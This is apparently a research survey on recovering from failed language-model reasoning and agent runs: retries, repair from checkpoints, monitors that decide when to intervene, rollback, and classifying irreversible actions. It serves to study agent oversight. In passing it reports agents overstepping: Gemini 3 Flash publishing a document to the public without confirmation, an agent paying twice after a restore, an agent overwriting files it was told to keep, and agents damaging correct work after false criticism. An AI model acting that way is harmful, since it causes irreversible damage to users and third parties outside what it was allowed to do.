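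- Spread is the share of tokens with a positive excess.
- Concentration is the largest excess divided by the average.
- Temperature sensitivity is the variance of the current model's log-probabilities at the token with the largest excess. It indicates how far a change in temperature would shift the probabilities there.

The routing rule puts the three features on a common scale and acts on the highest. If spread is highest, the rule mixes at every token. If concentration is highest, it mixes only at a suspect position. If temperature sensitivity is highest, it sets the temperature to 1.5 at a suspect position. If all three are below average, it mixes at a random position.

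The rule ignores the meaning of the text, but it needs the earlier checkpoint's probabilities, which operators usually can't get when they use a model through a commercial service.

### Which failures responded to what

The main experiment used four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about the output of short programs. A problem counted as failed if at least one of up to ten attempts was wrong, so the pool includes problems that the models usually solve. The 1,423 failed problems, counted separately for each model, split into three groups:

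- For 43%, a retry was enough.
- For 37%, retries failed at least half the time and another intervention did at least five percentage points better.
- For 20%, nothing tested worked.

The 37% group probably includes many problems where no intervention has a real advantage, because Islah and colleagues compared the highest of the four interventions' measured success rates with that of retries. If retries and all four interventions had a true success rate of 20%, and each got ten attempts per problem, the best intervention would still beat retries on about 70% of problems by chance. On those problems, an intervention picked at random would appear to beat retries by about seven percentage points.

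Selecting problems by their earlier failures avoids this bias. Among program-output questions that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed five times in a row, three more retries solved 10%, while three attempts with mixing at a random position solved 57%. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the science questions, the corresponding rates were 13% and 14%. The benefit of altered sampling can therefore vary greatly with the model and task.

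Part of the benefit may come from the earlier checkpoint being better at some tasks. On 50 code-execution problems, the smallest model solved 38% after its reasoning training, its earlier checkpoint solved 66%, and the best mixture solved 72%. An operator could get most of the gain here by using the earlier checkpoint alone.

### A routing gain that disappears overall

On the 37% group, the routing rule raised the success rate by 12.2 points, from 16.3% with retries to 28.5%. It lowered the rate by 7.2 points on the other problems, so the overall rate across all 1,423 problems was almost unchanged, at 37.2% with retries and 37.3% with the rule. To improve the overall result, a live monitor would have to identify the 37% group in advance, and none of the tests that Islah and colleagues tried did this well enough.

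The features also contribute little to the gain. Choosing among the interventions at random gained 10.2 points on the same group.

Raising the temperature at one position, which keeps the token ranking, gained 9.2 points on the 37% group, about the same as the 9.3 points from mixing at one position. In a separate check, mixing changed the ranking at the chosen position in 93% to 99% of successful repairs, but also in 96% to 98% of failed ones. These results don't support the idea that interventions work by displacing the top token. The single-position methods also keep the trace up to the chosen position, which could explain some of their advantage over retries.

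Islah and colleagues tested whether the features could predict the best option for a single problem. In the 507 cases where one option beat the next best by more than five points, always guessing the most common winner was right 50.5% of the time, and predictions from the features were no better. A regression that added 14 measures of similarity among a problem's failed traces was right 48.5% of the time. The features may help to set a default for one model and one kind of task, but they can't be used to pick the best option for an individual failure.

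They did separate groups of problems with different retry success rates. Retries solved 39.6% of the problems in one cluster and 65.1% in another. However, about 80% of the first cluster came from two models on the science questions, while much of the second came from grade-school mathematics, so the gap may only reflect how hard the problems were.

### Continuing from the last valid step

To repair a reasoning trace, a model needs a good place to resume. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for one in competition mathematics traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They split each trace at blank lines, had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid steps, and had people check the marks. More than 85% of the transitions from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the trace.

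Subhnil and colleagues' PIT steps came much later. The models and problems differ, but a trace can also stay recoverable long after its first error.

Zhu and colleagues also sampled several alternative continuations from the last valid step before the error. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. Those prefixes were therefore usable, but keeping them may have been no better than retrying, since the same models might have solved the same problems from scratch. An operator would also have to recognize the correct answer among the continuations.

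Their GUARD method intervenes during the attempt, without waiting for a failure. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each step, it compares the entropy of the next token with the entropy of the trace so far.
2. If the value is above the 90th percentile, it generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is ordinary, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the others.
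4. Once less than 20% of the token budget remains, it stops branching and ends the reasoning the next time the model is about to write "Wait".

GUARD raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B. The DeepSeek model's average output grew from about 6,000 tokens to 6,700.

Most of that gain depends on the last step, the forced ending. Without it, the DeepSeek model's accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the unmodified model. Under a limit of 10,000 tokens, GUARD seems to help largely by getting the model to answer before it runs out of tokens. The branching step also doesn't check correctness, so it can keep a wrong continuation that the model is confident in.

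### Repair with an exact checker

In some settings a program can check every action. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, for which a model writes a program that prints a list of moves. A simulator replays the moves until it reaches an illegal one. The model then gets one more call to plan the remaining moves, given the last valid state, the latest valid moves, the legal next moves and the error message.

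Mazaheri tested recovery by executing a third of a correct plan, inserting a wrong action and asking the model to take over. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered in 80.7% of 550 cases with the checkpoint information, and in 20.7% when it saw only an error message and the state after the wrong action. For GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on, the figures were 59.6% and 3.1%.

The models benefited from the information about the valid state, not from keeping the completed moves. When they received the same information but planned again from the beginning, Gemini succeeded in 82.4% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 94.5%. Planning again from the beginning is close to an ordinary retry, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 86.3% of Mazaheri's main puzzle set with its first plan, so it could do well here by solving the puzzle afresh.

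On errors the models made themselves, repair had mixed results compared with a retry that used the same number of calls. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by six of the eight configurations tested. In the other two, the difference between repair and retry was within the noise.

| Model | First plan only | With a retry | With a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
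| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 25.8 | 34.2 | 10.8 |

Repair did clearly better than retry for Gemma and Gemini, and clearly worse for Nemotron and for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Mazaheri attributes this pattern to how much of the first plan was valid. Repair can reuse most of a plan that fails near its end, but has nothing to reuse if the plan is empty.

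Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Mazaheri set the temperature to zero, at which a model should always choose its top token. This puts retries at a disadvantage because they are likely to closely resemble the first plan. Also, a repair happens only after the first plan fails, so it can't lower the success rate by itself. Nemotron's drop from 25.8% to 10.8% must therefore come from worse first plans in the repair runs, and some of the other differences may have the same cause.

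Mazaheri also proposes a rule for choosing between retry and repair. If fewer than 15% of the planned moves are valid, the system retries; otherwise it repairs. For example, a 20-move plan that fails at move 3 has two valid moves, or 10%, so the system retries. The rule beat both always retrying and always repairing for two of four open models. But for the three stronger models, it chose repair on only one to three of 120 puzzles, so the experiment barely tested its ability to choose between them.

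### Offering earlier edits to a new attempt

A stopped run on a software task may leave useful edits, but these tasks rarely have a checker that can approve each step. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, when the monitor raises an alarm, the system lets the run finish its next group of edits and saves the difference from the original code. The same model then starts over with a full budget and none of the earlier conversation. It gets a tool to view, apply or remove the saved edits, which are not applied at first and come with a warning that they are unverified.

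Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without any stopping. With a target false abort rate of 25%, it solved 66.8% when restarted without the edits (a cold restart) and 71.8% when offered the edits. The published percentages imply the following counts over 500 runs.

| | Cold restart | Edits offered |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped failures that the new attempt solved | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
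| Stopped successes that the new attempt failed | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Net change in solved runs | +1 | +26 |
| Extra tokens compared with no stopping | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The edits rescued ten more failures and prevented 15 losses, so they helped mainly by limiting the damage from false aborts. A run that was about to succeed often had a good fix under way, which the new attempt could adopt. Among stopped runs that would have succeeded, the new attempts failed on 8.8% when the system waited for the edits to settle before saving them, compared with 18.8% when it saved them at the moment of the alarm.

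Two other models gained less. At the same setting, offering the edits raised Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.0% and Gemma 4 31B from 62.2% to 65.2%. Cold restarts raised them to 49.8% and 63.6%, respectively.

These results favor restarting more than the replays of Srinivasan and colleagues do. In those replays, a new attempt had only the leftover tokens, whereas here it had a full budget, which the operator paid for.

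### When a checker finds little to keep

A program can easily check the arithmetic in written mathematics. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, did this with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old, weak model that solved 27.8% of the GSM8K test questions on its first attempt. For the retries, a program diagnosed the type of error, and the new prompt included worked examples chosen for that type.

These retries solved 18.5% of 1,068 failed training questions, compared with 15.1% for retries without the diagnosis. The diagnosis was almost always right on these questions, but only 59% of the time on the test set, where a classifier had to supply it.

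A detector flagged 540 test answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the right ones, for a net gain of eight. As in Jain and Vedam's calculation for alarms, the benefit depends on how the retries turn out. If R is the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects and D is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, replacing every flagged answer breaks even when a share D / (R + D) of them is wrong. Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong to break even, and 87.6% were. With the same number of retries and the same correction rate, a detector that flagged only wrong answers would have gained about 66 questions out of 1,319. Hegde concludes that repair is the bottleneck for this model.

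Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation, and in about half of these the first equation was the false one. Hegde therefore estimates that at most about 16% of failures contain a correct prefix that a repair could keep.

The tank problem shows why 16% is too low as a general limit. Every equation in the failed attempt is true, including 12 + 4 = 16, so the arithmetic checker would find no error and no place to resume, even though step 1 is correct and worth keeping. The 16% is better read as the share of failures in which this checker can find a prefix.

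### Why the results differ

Much depends on whether the operator has a checker to trust. Mazaheri's simulator is exact, while an arithmetic checker passes a wrong plan as long as its sums are right. GUARD has only the model's own confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how much the quality of the checker matters. Suppose a solution has N steps, the system makes up to k attempts at each, and it keeps the first one that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and an accepted step is wrong with probability at most e, then

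P(every kept step is correct) ≥ [(1 − ρᵏ)(1 − e)]ᴺ

More attempts per step reduce ρᵏ, the chance that the checker rejects all of them, but don't reduce e, the error rate among accepted steps. With 100 steps, 12 attempts at each, half of all attempts rejected and e at 0.02%, the bound is about 96%. If e is 1%, the chance that all 100 steps are correct is at most 37%, however many attempts the system makes. A later step might still repair an earlier error, but a procedure that treats accepted steps as correct has no reason to recheck them.

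With a reliable checker, repairing individual steps can take much less computation than starting over. Suppose a calculation has three steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds one time in eight, so full retries take 24 steps on average. Checking each step and repeating it until it is right takes six steps on average, plus the computation for the checks.

Repair also requires a local error. It keeps most of the work if the first mistake comes late, but if the mistake is in the first step or the whole approach is wrong, a repair amounts to a retry preceded by misleading material. Mazaheri found that repair did better relative to retry when the failed plans had longer valid prefixes. A restart with optional edits falls between repair and retry, because the new attempt need not use the earlier material.

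The results also depend on whether the model can solve the problem at all. In Mazaheri's experiment, strong models were solving puzzles well within their ability, and almost any method that gave them a valid state and another call did well. LLaMA-2 mostly couldn't solve the questions it had just failed, so even a good diagnosis added only 3.4 points. The 20% of problems that no intervention fixed in the study by Islah and colleagues may also be beyond the model's ability. For problems like these, the operator has to use a stronger model, add a new tool or stop.

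### A procedure for a monitor

The table combines these results into a procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole. The monitor checks the rows from top to bottom and takes the first action whose condition holds.

| Condition | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The failure score is below a threshold set on successful attempts | Continue | Tested on recorded attempts; the threshold needs data from the same model and kind of task |
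| An exact checker accepts at least 15% of the planned actions, and the system can return to the last valid state | Repair from that state | Tested on puzzles, where some models did better with a retry; the 15% cutoff is almost untested |
| There is no exact checker, but the attempt left usable work | Restart and offer that work as optional | Tested with three models on one software benchmark, for 20% to 44% more tokens |
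| Retries of similar failures succeed often enough to pass the break-even test | Retry, and lower the estimate after each failure | Break-even test checked on one weak model; updating after failures comes from restart theory and was tested on search programs |
| Retries keep failing, and altered sampling has worked for this model and kind of task | Apply the intervention that worked best there | Tested on small models with mixed results; choosing for each problem separately did not work |
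| None of the above | Give up, or pass the problem to a person or a stronger model | Untested as the end of this sequence |

Most written reasoning has neither an exact checker nor a saved product such as a code edit, so the next step after computing the failure score would usually be deciding whether to retry. To measure R and D for that decision, the operator can use problems with known answers, retrying a sample of flagged attempts while also letting the originals finish.

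## Self-recovery and irreversible actions in agents

When a model only writes text, discarding a failed trace returns it to the original problem. An agent can also edit files, change account settings and send messages, and the effects remain after the operator discards the trace. A fresh attempt then starts from an altered state, and its chance of success may differ from V(0), the chance from the original problem. The restarts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* avoided this because each one began from the original code, but an operator can't undo a message that has reached a customer.

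### Errors the agent can't fix and states nobody can restore

A coding agent that keeps rewriting the wrong function may never find the bug, but version control can restore the original code. An agent that emails a customer the wrong appointment date can send a correction and may still complete the task, but nobody can unsend the first email. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's order history and has no other record to rebuild it from, the agent can't fix the error and nobody can restore the data.

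Rollouts measure only whether the agent can still finish the task. After an agent sends the wrong email, the continuation value could be close to 1 even though the email can't be unsent. An irreversible action creates a dead end only if it makes the goal unreachable, as deleting orders does when the task needs them.

### How often agents recover unaided

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) measured how often agents resolve their own errors by continuing. Its dataset, ReInBench (October 2026), contains 1,259 recorded runs and 1,403 errors. The desktop runs, in office programs and browsers, come from agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the web runs come from an agent built on GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation.

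At step 3 of one run on an airline's website, the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and then typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8 to resume the search.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 986 | 273 |
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors that self-recovered | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
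| Longest recovery, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The gap in recovery between desktop and web tasks may come mostly from how the runs were set up and recorded, rather than from the tasks themselves. The web runs used a different model and agent program, and their records contain no screenshots, so annotators had less evidence to confirm a recovery. The choice of model clearly affects recovery, since on desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

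The medians cover only errors that recovered, so they understate how long a typical error lasts. Half of the desktop recoveries took no more than two steps, which is about 27 of every 100 errors. Of the other 73, about 27 recovered later. An error that has lasted more than two steps therefore has at most about a 37% chance of recovering, down from 55% at the start.

Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion in the 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Partial recovery looks no better than no recovery, but it requires at least two errors, whereas runs in the other groups may have just one. Easier tasks could also produce both more recoveries and more completions. About a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so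 some unrecovered errors evidently did not prevent completion.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But every pair of errors they examined began with one the agent had recovered from, so the same pattern would appear if some types of error were easier to fix.

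An error counts as recovered once it no longer obstructs the task, so the wrong email in the earlier example would count as recovered after the correction.

### Predicting whether an error will last

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover. Its input is the task goal and up to five steps, ending with the error. These steps include the agent's reasoning and actions, the feedback it received and any screenshots.

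Several classifiers score this material using numerical representations of the text, the screenshots and both together. Separately, a language model examines the same steps and predicts whether the error will last or the agent will recover. A logistic regression then combines the results, weighting each classifier's score according to the language model's prediction. The weight is w + v if the language model predicts a lasting error and w − v if it predicts recovery, where w and v are fitted for each classifier.

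Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks that it had not seen in training. They report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for lasting errors and the F1 for recovered ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Always predicting recovery would score 36% to 40% here. The counts in the last column are inferred from the published percentages.

| Agent's model | ReCoF, Macro-F1 | Language model alone, Macro-F1 | Lasting errors missed | "Will last" predictions that were wrong | Lasting errors in the test |
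|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 25% | 30% | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 36% | 28% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 41% | 29% | 18 |

An operator who intervened only when ReCoF predicted a lasting error would miss a quarter to two-fifths of lasting errors. Nearly a third of the interventions would go to agents that were about to recover anyway. For the two newer models, the gain over the language model alone comes from very few cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF caught on average fewer than two more lasting errors than the language model alone.

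The researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error. Live use would be harder because a monitor would first have to detect the error. Duan and colleagues also carried out no interventions, so their results don't show whether acting on the predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

### Wait or intervene

Suppose a monitor reports an error. The operator can let the agent take its next action or intervene first. The choice depends on these quantities:

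- q, the chance that the agent recovers if it continues
- w, the cost of the extra steps while the operator waits
- F, the cost of dealing with the error later if it lasts
- a, the chance that the next action does permanent harm, and L, the cost of that harm
- k, the full cost of intervening now, including any damage to a run that would have recovered

Intervening is cheaper when

w + (1 − q) × F + a × L > k

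The table uses invented amounts of $0.10 for w, $3 for F, $1,000 for L and $1.80 for k. The first three values of q are ReInBench's average recovery rates and the estimate for an error still open after two steps.

| Situation | q | a | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New error on a desktop task | 0.55 | 0 | $1.45 | Wait |
| The same error, still open after two steps | 0.37 | 0 | $1.99 | Intervene |
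| New error on a web task | 0.33 | 0 | $2.11 | Intervene |
| Run looks healthy, but the next action emails every customer | 0.95 | 1% | $10.25 | Intervene |

In the last row, the failure score is only 0.05, which on its own is far too low to justify abandoning the run. Stopping is still right because the possible harm is so large, and it would be right at any chance of harm above 0.155%. The stop can also be a pause in which a person confirms the action, so after a false alarm the run continues with only a short delay for review.

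The value of *a* can't be determined from a failure score, because a run can fail harmlessly or complete its task while doing damage. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions moved from an internal analysis to mass public distribution, and Gemini 3 Flash published the document without asking for confirmation. A monitor looking for stalled progress would have had little to flag, since the agent was following its instructions.

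The cost of intervening, k, can also be large. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) measured the effect of an intervention by running household tasks twice from the same point. The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, looked at its surroundings again in one run and continued without looking in the other. Among 106 tasks, the extra look rescued two runs and ruined six when the agent's information was correct. When the researchers had given the agent outdated information, the extra look rescued 17 runs and ruined 10.

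Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to predict success with and without the extra look, and to intervene only when the look improved the predicted chance of success by enough. In 300 test runs, the policy raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures. A simpler policy that intervened about as often, based only on signs of a faulty observation, gained 2.00 percentage points. The difference between the two policies was not statistically clear.

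Accurate prediction doesn't prevent this kind of damage. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) used a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic flagged a likely failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA questions, every version of this intervention cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by at least 25 percentage points, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most four.

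Their break-even rule is the same as the one for Hegde's retries, but uses the overall failure rate. In a pilot on household tasks with Qwen3-8B, interventions rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded, so intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain, and the best version raised success by 2.8 points in the full test.

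The wording of an intervention can also do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents by telling them that their correct work was faulty. Some agents then damaged that work, more often when they had just finished it than when saved evidence supported it. A monitor that reports a suspected error as a fact could have the same effect.

### Rolling back the conversation

An operator who intervenes can roll the agent back to a point before the error. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey tested rollback in August 2026 on research tasks and tasks with mock tools, mostly with small open models.

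Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. At each step it predicts measurements such as text features and tool use, then adds up how far the actual values depart from the prediction:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the standardized surprise at step t, and κ is a small allowance for normal variation. The sum can reveal a slow drift that no single step would show. The whole process takes under a millisecond per step. However, a monitor calibrated on one model performed near chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibration raised the AUROC to 0.885.

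Two simple programmed checks worked better than the monitor. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and the other confirmed that it had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

To repair 55 wrong runs, Dubey rolled each one back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let the agent continue with different instructions.

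| Instruction after rollback | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None (a fresh sample) | 16% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| Name of the failed check | 45% |
| Details of the failed check, with values | 36% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the 45% result was clearly better than a fresh sample. Supplying the values did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. It did not spoil any correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any of them.

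Rollback did not help when a tool itself was broken, because the new attempt received the same bad result. The monitor could still save steps in such cases by ending the run. In five runs where the agent looped, it stopped the agent after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Restoring files as well

Dubey's rollback rebuilds the conversation, which is enough when the agent has only looked things up. If the agent has changed files, those need to be restored too. AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the working directory together at each step. The agent can choose an earlier checkpoint to return to and write a short note about what went wrong, which it keeps after the rewind.

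The system was tested on 82 engineering tasks with hidden checklists. After each submission, the agent was told the first item it had failed. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

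Rewinding the conversation without also rewinding the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent's record no longer matched the files and it worked from false assumptions about them.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested continuing and rewinding on 50 runs that had failed the same checklist item five times in a row. Continuing recovered 8% of the runs, and rewinding recovered 30%. Both methods used the same prompt to try a different approach, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

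In one task, an agent had to repair a program for astronomical image files, produce a catalogue and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It repaired the program but ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Without rewind, the agent later created new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. A version that started over recovered the files each time but lost the finished repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step just before it produced the catalogue, kept the repairs and completed the task.

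### What a checkpoint leaves out

AgentRewind can restore only the files in its working directory. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that undoing file edits while programs keep running leaves the programs' memory inconsistent with the files, so a full checkpoint must include that memory.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not reverse its effects on systems outside the operator's control. In *ACRFence* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues had an agent make a simulated bank payment, then restored it to a point before the payment. The agent paid again with a new reference number, so the bank's check for duplicates did not catch it. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. A record of completed payments, stored outside the checkpoint, would let the system block the second payment.

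Rollback can also destroy other people's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when a second person edits a file after the agent has edited it. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the second person's edit every time. Merging preserved that edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

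Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. They use these conditions to sort tool calls into five classes before the agent acts.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Viewing pending changes in the version control program Git |
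| R1 | Exactly restorable | Saving a version in Git |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's list of changes to be saved |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Running a query that changes database rows |

The reversibility labels are drafts, and the right class for an action often depends on circumstances. For example, undoing a commit in Git restored everything in ordinary cases but lost information about an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When Sufi reviewed 148 labels with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others put the action in a less reversible class.

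Some systems already screen actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call and aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence for a proposed action, so that a reviewer can inspect it before approving the action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a check that caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands with a 10.0% false alarm rate. Validity checks cannot replace screening for harmful actions, because a valid command can still delete the wrong directory.

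Asking a person to approve every risky action takes time. In a replay of 1,209 ordinary runs, one of Waghmare and Sufi's policies would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. Saving a copy first can make approval unnecessary for some private file edits, but it removed only one of the 1,904 requests in that replay.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better planning can't make an irreversible action easier to undo, and that only changes to the tools can, such as adding a way to cancel an order or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. This is true of actions the agent has already taken, but a better model could still take fewer actions that need undoing.
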